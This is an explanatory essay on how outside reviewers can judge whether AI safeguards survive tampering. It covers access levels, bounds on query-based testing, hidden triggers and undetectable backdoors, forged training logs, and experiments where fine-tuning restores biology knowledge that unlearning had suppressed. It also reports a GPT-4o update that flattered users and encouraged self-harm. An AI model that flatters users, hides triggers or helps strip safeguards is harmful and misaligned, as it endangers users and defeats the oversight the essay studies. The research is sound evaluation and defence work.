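# Why judging whether an AI safeguard will hold can require knowing how the model was trained

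## What a safeguard review has to establish, and what reviewers can be given

A large language model is a neural network that writes text. The companies that build these models usually train them to withhold certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A measure meant to keep a model from giving such help is called a safeguard. Outside reviewers, including government institutes, non-profit groups and academics, test safeguards mostly by sending the model questions and reading its answers.

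Suppose a reviewer receives two models that both refuse every harmful request on the reviewer's list and handle ordinary questions well. The developers intend to publish the weights, the billions of numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone will be able to download either model and train it further. The reviewer has to say which model will still refuse after that. The reviewer can't tell from the identical refusals, because one model may contain almost no knowledge of pathogens, while the other may contain a great deal and have only learned to refuse, in a way that a few minutes of further training would undo.

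Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) produced much the same situation on purpose in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to the same open model. All eight resulting models scored close to guessing on a multiple-choice test. After attacks on their internals, their scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.71, and the highest matched the original model's. The model that held at 0.36 had also lost much of its fluency, so even that result needs some care. The models differed in durability, which is how far a safeguard survives changes to the model of a stated kind and budget.

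### Safeguards inside the weights

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when the developer trains it on trillions of word fragments. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on a far smaller dataset to shape its behaviour, including when it refuses requests.

Refusal training happens in that later stage. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests on its own, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to answer them.

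Removing the knowledge is a different aim, and there are two ways to pursue it. Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training text before the model is trained. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge from a model that has already learned it.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make either sort of safeguard hard to reverse. In one common version, the developer simulates an attacker's changes during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack has little effect. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied its method to both weapons-related knowledge and refusals, and presented it as the first to withstand the attacks the study considered. Other groups later re-tested that claim.

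Developers also add filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

### Who changes the model

The attack that takes the least effort is a jailbreak, in which the user disguises or rephrases a request until the model complies. Jailbreaks don't change the model, and both closed and open models are vulnerable to them.

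A model's refusals can weaken even when no one is attacking it, for example when a company fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) traces part of the damage to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety data. The more similar they were, the more easily jailbreaks worked afterwards, even when the fine-tuning data was entirely benign. A reviewer needs at least a sample of the safety data to use this finding, and questioning the model is a poor way to get one.

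Tampering means changing a model's weights, or its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), in a way that weakens a safeguard. Attackers usually do this by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several other methods, such as deleting some of the weights, storing them at lower precision, or merging two models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, only defences the developer built in beforehand can help, because an attacker who runs the fine-tuning has no reason to constrain it.

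Changes to the weights can also threaten a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and several published demonstrations of tampering used such services. Thieves may also take the weights. Che and colleagues therefore count leaked models and models with fine-tuning services among those that need tampering tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats changes to the weights as a threat only to open-weight models, on the ground that users of a closed model cannot reach them, but this does not account for these cases.

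If the developer offers no fine-tuning and guards the weights well, durability matters much less. The developer can screen traffic, ban accounts and withdraw a model that misbehaves, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it reverted a GPT-4o update after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A model cannot be recalled once its weights are published. For a closed model, durability protects against misuse if the weights are stolen, so its value depends on how likely theft is. Tampering tests are still useful for closed models because they can give a cautious estimate of what prompts not yet invented could draw out. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, fine-tuning attacks generally drew out more than the best prompt attacks did.

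### Kinds of access

Most of the terms for reviewer access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the reviewer can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the reviewer can inspect weights and activations, fine-tune the model, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result. With de facto white-box access, the reviewer can run any of these procedures indirectly but cannot copy the weights.

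Outside-the-box access covers information about how a model was developed: methods, code, documentation, training data, internal test results, and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as how large a step the weights take at each update). It is separate from access to the model itself, so a reviewer may have a full copy of the weights without knowing how they were produced, or complete training records without ever having queried the model.

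*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates "model access" from "model information". But it classifies fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data as grey-box access, while the 2024 paper classifies it as white-box. The difference matters for durability because fine-tuning is what a reviewer most needs to do. A label such as "grey-box" is therefore less informative than a plain statement of whether the reviewer could query the model, whether they could fine-tune it, and how much they knew about its recipe (the method, data, hyperparameters, order of stages and architecture).

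### Finding a failure and certifying that there is none

One successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful attack shows little about whether it will hold. Casper and colleagues write in the audit paper that a finite number of queries to a black-box system cannot guarantee anything about it without further assumptions. There are vastly more possible strings of twenty word fragments than particles in the known universe, too many to test them all, so the model may be able to give a worse answer than any a tester has found.

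Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the asymmetry a statistical form. They write a requirement as a function g of the model f, and count f as compliant when g(f) ≤ 0. A worst-case requirement then reads

$$g(f)=\max_{x\in S}\ \ell(f(x),x)-\eta$$

where S is a set of inputs, ℓ measures the harm in an output, and η is the most harm the rule tolerates. An auditor who presumes compliance can reject that presumption on good evidence. The auditor can never obtain a statistically significant confirmation of it.

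Durability puts a second maximum in front of the first. Let A_B be every modification an attacker can carry out with budget B, and let a(f) be the model after modification a:

$$g_B(f)=\max_{a\in A_B}\ \max_{x\in S}\ \ell\big(a(f)(x),x\big)-\eta$$

A reviewer who can only query the model can try different inputs but can't test how the safeguard holds up when the model is modified. Fine-tuning access lets the reviewer try some modifications, though never all of them.

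A certificate that a safeguard will hold has to state a fine-tuning budget. Casper and colleagues hold in a 2026 paper that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and if so, a certificate without a budget would be false for every model. The budget's unit matters too, because according to the same paper, thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attack results also vary with the learning rate, the training algorithm and the choice of data, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* finds that studies assume such different attackers that their results are hard to compare. A usable verdict has to name the test, the score, the kind of tampering, the range of settings and the amount of data. It would still not cover an attacker who skips training and pastes a textbook into the prompt, which can be enough to get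 answers from a model that never learned the subject.

Cen and Alur also consider presuming that a model is non-compliant until the evidence shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives it a reason to disclose. To meet that burden, the developer needs a way to infer from the attacks people have tried how the safeguard would fare against attacks nobody has tried. In Cen and Alur's terms, the auditor needs a "model", a set of assumptions about how the system generates the evidence, and without one the auditor cannot even define the test's error rates. The training recipe is an obvious source of such assumptions. If the dangerous documents never entered pretraining, an attacker has to supply the knowledge, and the effort this takes might set a minimum for every fine-tuning attack, though that has to be tested empirically.

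### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues (2024) object not only that there are too many possible inputs to test, but also that a black-box reviewer cannot examine the system's parts separately. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter behind it, and the two would hold up very differently if someone stole the weights. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access lets the reviewer search for failures more effectively, since gradients help to construct attacks and fine-tuning can reveal dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access helps the reviewer direct that search. A proper fine-tuning test, for example, needs well-chosen hyperparameters, which may take weeks or months to find and which the developer already has. A reviewer can also better judge an attempted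 fix with the dataset used for it and the weights from before and after. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue more bluntly, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, that current outside testing mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them test a trained model by querying it. The same training data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, hyperparameters and learning algorithm, and the training procedure alone does not determine the model either. Only tests on the trained model examine the one people will actually use. Auditors can reuse query tests unchanged when the developer switches architecture, and can run them before release on situations that have not yet come up. The tests are also comparatively cheap and expose few trade secrets. Cen and Alur state explicitly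 that black-box access does not suffice in every context, but add that access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary, because a scalable audit cannot be tailored to the peculiarities of each system.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, and much of the remaining difference comes from the property being audited. Cen and Alur's running example is a New York City law on hiring software, which requires selection rates across groups of applicants. Sampling estimates these rates well because they are averages, whereas durability depends on the worst case among models that do not exist yet. Their best argument is that evidence ought to come from the actual system. For an open-weight release, the actual systems include the fine-tuned copies, so this argument supports letting reviewers fine-tune the model, since they cannot test such a copy otherwise. Cen and Alur list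 "unlearning" audits among the cases that may call for additional knowledge, but they seem to mean the deletion of particular training data rather than of a dangerous subject.

Training records alone are still not enough to certify a model, because two runs of the same recipe may produce different models, and a developer may get a step wrong without noticing. It is harder to say whether knowing the recipe helps a reviewer who can already fine-tune the model.

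### Four levels of recipe

"The recipe" can mean one word or many terabytes, so the question has no single answer. Four levels of detail are worth keeping apart.

| Level | What the reviewer holds | What it adds in the case of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the method | "Filtered biology data", "unlearning" | A first guess at which attacks to try |
| Description of the pipeline | The stages in order, how the filter or the unlearning works, what training followed | Visible gaps, such as a later stage that put the removed subject back |
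| Statistics and samples of the data | The share of text on sensitive subjects, estimates of what slipped past the filter, excerpts from the safety data | A check on the filter's misses, and a comparison of the safety data with likely fine-tuning data |
| Full data with hyperparameters | Datasets, code and settings, ideally with the weights from before and after | The means to rebuild the safeguard, or to train a control model without it |

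Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure as minimal, substantial or comprehensive, and most of the items in the table come from their lists. Their order differs somewhat from the table's because they grade items by what a developer risks by sharing them. For example, they count statistics on what passed the filters as substantial disclosure and the description of how the developer curated the data as comprehensive.

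The name of a method is certainly not enough to judge a safeguard. Casper and colleagues (2026) report that filtering has sharply reduced biological knowledge in some models, while one implementation applied to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective. They add that exact comparison is difficult because developers' published model documentation often omits how much data the filter removed. They also read the reports on ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Four did not mention safety-minded data curation, and two gave it one to three sentences. A developer may have curated its data without reporting it, but the omission leaves an outsider at the first level or below it.

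Each further level of disclosure carries more risk for the developer. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial product. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could copy curation methods and attackers could exploit leaked safety data, but they say that supervised reading rooms, expiring accounts and non-disclosure agreements, which other industries already use, reduce both risks. Reviewers may also be unable to verify what the developer discloses. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. The auditor can rule out material deception only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, a reviewer who receives a training recipe mostly has to trust that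 the developer followed it.

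## What theory says outputs, weights and training logs can prove

A fine-tuning attack acts on a model's weights, and two models with different weights can give the same answers. Write θ for the weights, a(θ) for the weights after attack a, and h for a score of the most harmful help the resulting model gives. With A_B again standing for the attacks possible within budget B, a reviewer of durability wants to know

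$$H_B(\theta)=\max_{a\in A_B} h\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

which is the worst harm score that any of these attacks reaches. A safeguard is durable when this number stays low, and the model's answers before the attack do not determine it.

### Same answers, different durability

A model with two weights is enough to show this. The example is an invented illustration, not a published result. Let the model compute f(x) = abx, and let an output of 1 for the input x = 1 stand for a refusal and an output of 2 for a harmful answer. An attacker fine-tunes the model on that one input with the target 2, using the loss ½(ab − 2)². One gradient step of size s changes the weights to

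$$a' = a + s\,(2-ab)\,b,\qquad b' = b + s\,(2-ab)\,a$$

A model with a = 1 and b = 1 and a model with a = 10 and b = 0.1 both compute f(x) = x, so they give the same output for every input.

| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the attack | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of size 0.1 | 1.21 | about 11.01 |
| After one step of size 0.001 | about 1.002 | about 1.100 |

With steps of 0.1, the model with unequal weights overshoots the target, and a second step takes its output to about −71. A reviewer who tried only this step size would see fine-tuning wreck the model without producing the harmful answer, and might well call the safeguard resistant. The model with equal weights passes 1.9 after seven steps. With steps of 0.001, the model with unequal weights gets there first, passing 1.9 after 22 steps, while the other needs more than 700.

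Whether a model is durable therefore depends on which attacks are in the stated set. If the attacker can take one step of any size up to 0.1, the model with equal weights reaches 1.21 at most, while a step of 0.01 brings the other model almost exactly to the target. If the one step can be any size, a step of about 0.41 breaks the model with equal weights too, so neither model is durable.

However many questions they ask, a reviewer who can only query the models has to give both the same estimate of the score after an attack. If the true scores differ, that estimate is wrong by at least half the difference for at least one model. The same construction works in many real networks. Where a layer uses the common ReLU function, a developer can multiply the weights leading into a unit by ten and divide those leading out of it by ten without changing any answer. Re-tests of one published method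 suggest that unstable gradients can be mistaken for resistance in real defences too.

### What a number of queries can rule out

In the toy model, the difference never appears in the answers. In other cases, harmful behaviour can appear, but only on inputs that testers rarely try. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an evaluation can be in those cases.

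The set-up compares a safe model with an unsafe one that has a hidden trigger. The two answer identically on inputs without the trigger. The evaluator asks m questions to estimate the average harm in real use. Each question has probability ε of containing the trigger, while a share δ of inputs in real use contains it, and δ can be far larger than ε. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested almost entirely on clear roads that a customer then drives where it snows. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

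A passive evaluator draws questions at random from a test set. For at least one of the two models, this evaluator's expected error is no smaller than

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that all m questions miss the trigger. When they do, the evaluator sees the same transcript from both models and so gives the same estimate for both. The true values differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. With no evidence to tell the models apart, the evaluator is on the wrong side half the time, and multiplying the two halves gives the factor of one quarter.

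An adaptive evaluator picks each question in the light of earlier answers. To defeat this, Srivastava places the trigger with a random hash function, which scatters it over the possible inputs so that earlier answers give no hint of where to look. The chance of finding it in m questions is then at most mε, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon)$$

Here ε has replaced δ because a trigger scattered at random turns up in real use, on average, no more often than in testing.

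Suppose the evaluator asks 10,000 questions and the trigger occurs in one input in a million. The chance of seeing it even once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, and a 95% chance would take about three million questions. If half of real use contained the trigger and L were 1, the passive bound would put the expected error at about 0.12 or more. The adaptive bound is only 0.00000025, but it concerns harm averaged over all use, and someone who wants instructions for a pathogen needs only one bad answer. If the evaluator has to estimate the worst answer instead of the average, εL becomes L in the same reasoning, and the bound rises to about L/4.

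Srivastava adds a cryptographic version, in which the trigger is the solution to a puzzle that only the holder of a secret key can solve. An evaluator with realistic computing power then has almost no chance of finding the trigger by asking the model questions. The argument fails if the evaluator can choose a solution first and then work out which puzzle it solves. A reviewer who found that calculation in the weights might be able to do this. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would detect.

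For white-box access, Srivastava considers a probe, a test on the model's internals that guesses whether the trigger is active. Let α₁ be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags, α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. The paper's claim is that

$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{p}$$

inputs from real use, and as many test inputs, suffice to estimate average harm to within r, with a probability of failure no higher than p. The rarity of the trigger in testing no longer appears. With a probe that is right 90% of the time in both directions, and with r and p both at 0.05, the formula asks for about 62,000 inputs of each kind.

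This result is much weaker than the bounds on black-box testing. An evaluator who has inputs from real use can run the model on them and average the harm. By the same inequality the proof uses, about 740 inputs would give the same precision without any probe. The proof also has an error in the step that corrects for the probe's mistakes. For example, if a trigger occurs in 10% of inputs, with full harm on those and none on the rest, the true average harm is 0.10, but with the 90% probe the published formulas converge on about 0.012. The underlying equations can be solved correctly, but the stated sample size doesn't follow from the proof as written. The paper is a preprint by one author. The error doesn't affect its passive bound, which rests on a standard argument.

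Real safeguards only partly fit the assumptions. Srivastava says that the bounds describe worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces hidden triggers. Jailbreaks that defeat refusal training tend to resemble each other, so a tester who knows the published ones does far better than random sampling. A model that merely refuses may also answer related textbook questions well, which reveals some of the knowledge it still has, whereas the theorems assume that nothing is revealed. The assumptions can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because attackers search for inputs that work, and δ can jump within a day of somebody posting a jailbreak.

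The bounds also apply only to querying a fixed model, not to fine-tuning it. A few training steps can remove a safeguard even from a model with no hidden trigger.

### Why the same weights can come from different data

A reviewer who holds the weights and can fine-tune them still can't run every attack in A_B. The developer's account of the training could help the reviewer choose which attacks to run, if the reviewer can trust it. The most detailed account is a complete log of the training run, and most of the theory on what such a log proves comes from privacy research. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, so researchers asked how a company could prove that a model no longer depends on someone's record. They, too, call deleting such records "unlearning".

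Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that neither the weights nor the log can prove it. Their argument starts from the way networks learn. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, the computer takes a small batch of b examples, works out how each would change the weights w, and applies the average:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{s}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell(w_t,x_i)$$

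The update uses only the average of the batch's gradients, so different batches can produce the same step. For a single weight, gradients of 3 and −1 average to 1, and so do gradients of 0 and 2. Anyone who sees only the weights before and after the step cannot tell which pair of examples the developer used.

A training log lists the weights at successive checkpoints, the batch used at each step and the settings. A verifier checks it by repeating steps and comparing the results with the recorded weights, allowing a small tolerance because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round differently. A dishonest developer can use that tolerance to hide an example. The developer keeps every checkpoint as it was and, wherever the example occurred, replaces the recorded batch with one that lacks the example but leads to nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues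 call this forging. The forged log passes the check without listing the example, and the model itself is unchanged.

Earlier work had proposed such logs as proof of ownership, to expose someone who steals a finished model and claims to have trained it. The thief has only the final weights and would need to invent the whole training history, whereas a developer who wants to hide the use of certain data already has a genuine log and needs to falsify only the steps that used that data.

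The main theorem of Thudi and colleagues turns on batch size. If σ² measures how much the update varies from one example to the next, the probability that a batch's update lies further than τ from the average update is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}$$

As the batch size b grows, all batches from the same source push the weights in almost the same direction, so one can replace another. A developer who can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples can therefore enlarge almost any dataset until an entirely separate dataset can forge it, at any tolerance above zero. The log from training on the enlarged dataset is then also consistent with training on the separate one. Thudi and colleagues conclude that "unlearned" can only mean that the developer ran a particular procedure, and that outsiders need a way to check that the developer ran it.

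They also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They used a crude method, drawing many random batches from the remaining examples and keeping the one whose update came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000, the forged step ended about 10⁻⁶ away from those weights. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴.

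The theorem covers less than a reviewer of safeguards might fear. It proves that forgeable datasets exist but doesn't show what they look like. It also assumes that both datasets come from the same source, while a developer who claims to have removed all virology from the training text is claiming that the source was different. To forge a record for that claim, the developer would need text on other subjects that imitates the effect of virology papers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such text exists.

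### How hard forging is in practice

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) dispute the claim that a forged training step is close enough to the real one. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, they give conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently on an actual checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including checkpoints that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They attribute the contradiction to the earlier work accepting an approximate match, whereas they require an exact one. They also found that small errors grow during training into clearly different final models.

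*The Measure of Deception* (2025) also concludes that forging is fundamentally limited, because only a very small part of all possible data has gradients that match a given target. To illustrate why a developer might try it anyway, the paper proves that a well-chosen replacement barely changes the final weights when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) near the training path. Deep networks don't generally have losses of that shape.

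Whether an approximate match is good enough depends on how much honest reruns differ. To measure this, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trained four small networks, repeated the recorded steps ten times and noted the largest discrepancy. They then ran the published forging attacks on the same logs.

For a digit-reading network, honest reruns on the same graphics card differed by about 10⁻⁸, and reruns on another model of card by about 10⁻⁷. The 10⁻⁶ error in the original forging experiment is therefore no longer negligible. The size of the forger's error depended on how much of a batch the forger had to replace and on the number format. Float32 is the ordinary format, while float16 and bfloat16 are shorter and save time and memory.

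| Examples replaced | Number format | Forger's error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | float32 or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One in 2,000 | float32 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One in 100 | bfloat16 | Between equal and about 10 times as large |

Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who has measured the honest errors carefully would catch all the existing attacks. They also looked for exact forgeries, and proved that in a fully connected network with batches of one, two different examples can never give the same gradient. With larger batches and certain network sizes, infinitely many exact substitutes exist, but most are not valid data. An image, for example, would need pixel values that no image file can hold. They suspect that finding valid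 substitutes is computationally infeasible, but have not proved it.

Baluta and colleagues hold that a verifier who reruns the training should set the error tolerance at zero, since a rerun with the original random seeds, software and hardware reproduces every step exactly. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that reruns match exactly on identical hardware with the deterministic setting switched on, but the same setting gave errors of about 10⁻⁶ on a different card. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ using one card would therefore reject an honest developer who had trained on the other, and loosening the tolerance would make forgery easier. Repeating every step of a large language model's training may also be impossible in practice, and the largest network in the study had under six million weights.

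*zkUnlearner* (2025) defines the forger's task more loosely and lets the substitute batch differ in size from the original. This gives a forger options that the measured attacks did not use, so the failure of those attacks doesn't rule out better ones.

How these results apply to a language model's safeguard depends on what the developer wants to hide. If a filter let a few dangerous documents through, each would be one example in a large batch, and developers commonly train large models in bfloat16. Those conditions are close to the last row of the table, where forging nearly works. A collection of virology papers would be much harder to hide, because the forger would have to succeed at every step that used one of them. Suliman and colleagues found that forging works worst when the model still has a high loss on the example being hidden, as it usually does early in training.

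However, a dishonest developer could more simply start from a model that had already learned the subject, or leave a later training stage out of the log. Suliman and colleagues point out that a log supports a claim about training data only if it starts from random weights.

### Training history as evidence

Privacy researchers define unlearning by comparing a model with one that has a particular training history. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms for Machine Unlearning*, for instance, treats unlearning as certified when the result is statistically hard to distinguish from a model retrained without the deleted data. *Forget Unlearning* argues that this is not enough even for privacy, because people may delete their records in response to a model they have seen, so the remaining records can reveal something about the deleted ones. Forging is a serious problem for any such definition,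 because if the same weights could have come from training with or without a record, the weights alone cannot show whether the model has unlearned it.

Durability, by contrast, depends only on the weights. If two training runs, one with virology papers and one without, arrived at exactly the same θ, every attack would have the same effect on both models, and H_B(θ) would be the same for both. Conversely, two runs of one recipe with different random seeds usually end in different weights, and one of the resulting models may withstand an attack that breaks the other.

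The recipe is therefore no part of durability. It is evidence about durability, much as a bridge's construction records are evidence about the load the bridge will carry. A reviewer who could run every attack in the set would have no use for it. Actual reviewers run a small selection T, and all they learn directly is a lower limit on the worst score:

$$\max_{a\in T} h\big(a(\theta)\big)\ \le\ H_B(\theta)$$

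Information about training affects the gap between the two sides. In the toy model, a reviewer who knew that the developer had multiplied one weight by ten and divided the other by ten would try smaller steps. With only two weights, the reviewer could work this out from the gradients alone. A hint about where to look helps much more when there are billions of weights and the reviewer must also choose the data, training algorithm and schedule. For example, a reviewer who knew that the developer had used refusal training would start with a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples. If the developer had filtered the pretraining data instead, the reviewer would spend more of the budget on attacks that teach the missing subject.

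Forged logs are a smaller problem for a safeguard review than for a deletion request. A person who demands the deletion of a record wants proof that it was deleted, and a log that fits two histories can't provide that. A reviewer judging whether a safeguard will hold can use an account that falls short of proof, and can test it against the results of attacks on the model. If a developer says the model was never trained on virology, but it scores at expert level on virology questions after brief fine-tuning on unrelated text, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the account, even if the log passes verification.

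Publishing a recipe, unlike showing it only to a reviewer, lets attackers read it. Knowing how the defence works may enlarge A_B, the set of attacks they can carry out. A reviewer who expects the recipe to become public therefore has to judge the safeguard against that larger set, even though the weights stay the same.

A false or incomplete account of how a model was trained can still mislead, and a true one is only as informative as what is known about the training method. A reviewer who learns that a developer used unlearning also needs to know how well other models trained that way have withstood attacks, which only experiments can show.

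## Experiments that compare ways of removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model from scratch several times and varied how they limited its knowledge of dangerous biology. Some of the models never saw most of the relevant text. The researchers trained another on all of it and then suppressed what it had learned. The architecture, settings and amount of training stayed the same, so any large difference in how well the safeguards hold most likely comes from the method used.

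### Keeping the text out

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, came half from web pages and half from richer material such as scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions.

The researchers took their definition of dangerous biology from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Its biology part covers subjects that someone making a weapon would need to understand, such as virology and reverse genetics, though the answers are fairly harmless in themselves. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects. A language model picked technical terms out of the papers, and after some sifting, 6,178 remained on a blocklist. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, or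 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

The "strong filter" removed everything flagged. The "weak filter" did the same for web documents, but in the annealing stage it used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents and kept about half of them, so it removed only 4.96% of the annealing data.

Both filters were imprecise. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but when the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news item on oil prices during the pandemic and an article on a cancelled basketball tournament. Filtering took little computation, though. The weak filter added 0.61% to the computation spent on training, and running the classifier in both stages would have added 0.83%.

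### Scrambling what the model has learned

For the rival method, the researchers chose circuit breaking, because Che and colleagues had rated it the best available against tampering. (They passed over TAR, the method of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, as costly and delicate.) Circuit breaking starts from a finished model. The developer leaves the original weights as they are and attaches small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to several layers. The developer then runs harmful and harmless text through the model and compares the activations h(x), computed with the adapters, with the original activations h₀(x). In outline, training adjusts the adapters to minimise

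$$\lVert h(x_{\text{harmless}})-h_0(x_{\text{harmless}})\rVert+\max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_{\text{harmful}}),\,h_0(x_{\text{harmful}}))\big)$$

The first term preserves how the model processes harmless text. The cosine in the second term is 1 when the new and old activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At right angles, the later layers can no longer extract the information required to answer a question about viruses.

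A stronger version adds latent adversarial training, a form of tamper-resistant training in which the simulated attacker changes the activations.

### The scores before tampering

A model can score 46% on WMDP by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a cloze format, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the evaluator checks which answer has the highest probability under the model. The scores are in EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models.

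| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering and circuit breaking as comparable, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly ahead on cloze questions. But filtering is ahead on cloze questions only when circuit breaking is used without adversarial training. With it, circuit breaking scores the same as the strong filter and higher than the weak one.

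Averaged over the two formats, the model with the stronger circuit breaking scores 25.9%, almost exactly chance, and the strongly filtered model scores 29.9%. A reviewer who could only ask questions would reasonably conclude that circuit breaking had removed more knowledge. Attacks through the prompt would not have shown which method worked better either. Circuit breaking held up better when the researchers put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, but filtering held up better on average when they put an optimised string of characters before the question.

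### The scores after fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers for two passes, a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times per model, changing all the weights in two runs and training only low-rank adapters in the other two. A run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The test was demanding because WMDP's questions draw on the same body of papers.

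Every model's score rose. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the study, reports that the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only minor tampering. Both filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning.

The researchers also ran a milder test, fine-tuning the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The general articles had evidently taught the filtered models nothing useful for the test, so the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge.

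Earlier studies by Deeb and Roger (2024) and Łucki and colleagues (2024) had also found that fine-tuning brings back knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed. Their longest attacks ran for 1,570 and 3,000 steps, by O'Brien and colleagues' count, while Che and colleagues' longest ran for only 16. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five unlearning methods on a model with three billion weights. Each method had reduced the model's accuracy on a set of facts to zero. Fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of those facts brought back much of the rest. With most of the methods, harmless fine-tuning also brought knowledge back.

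*Deep Ignorance* calls filtering "tamper-resistant" if the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one after an attack. This is a modest standard, and EleutherAI expects that enough good data would defeat the filtering. Applying the standard also requires an unfiltered version of the same model for comparison. Training one took about five days on 128 processors even at this small size, and a reviewer of a commercial model will rarely have one. Without it, the reviewer can see how fast the score rises during an attack but not how much of the filtering's effect the attack has undone.

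### What filtering did not stop

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, the researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the WMDP papers, then tested models on those questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this improvement, because it disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, no combination of defences held.

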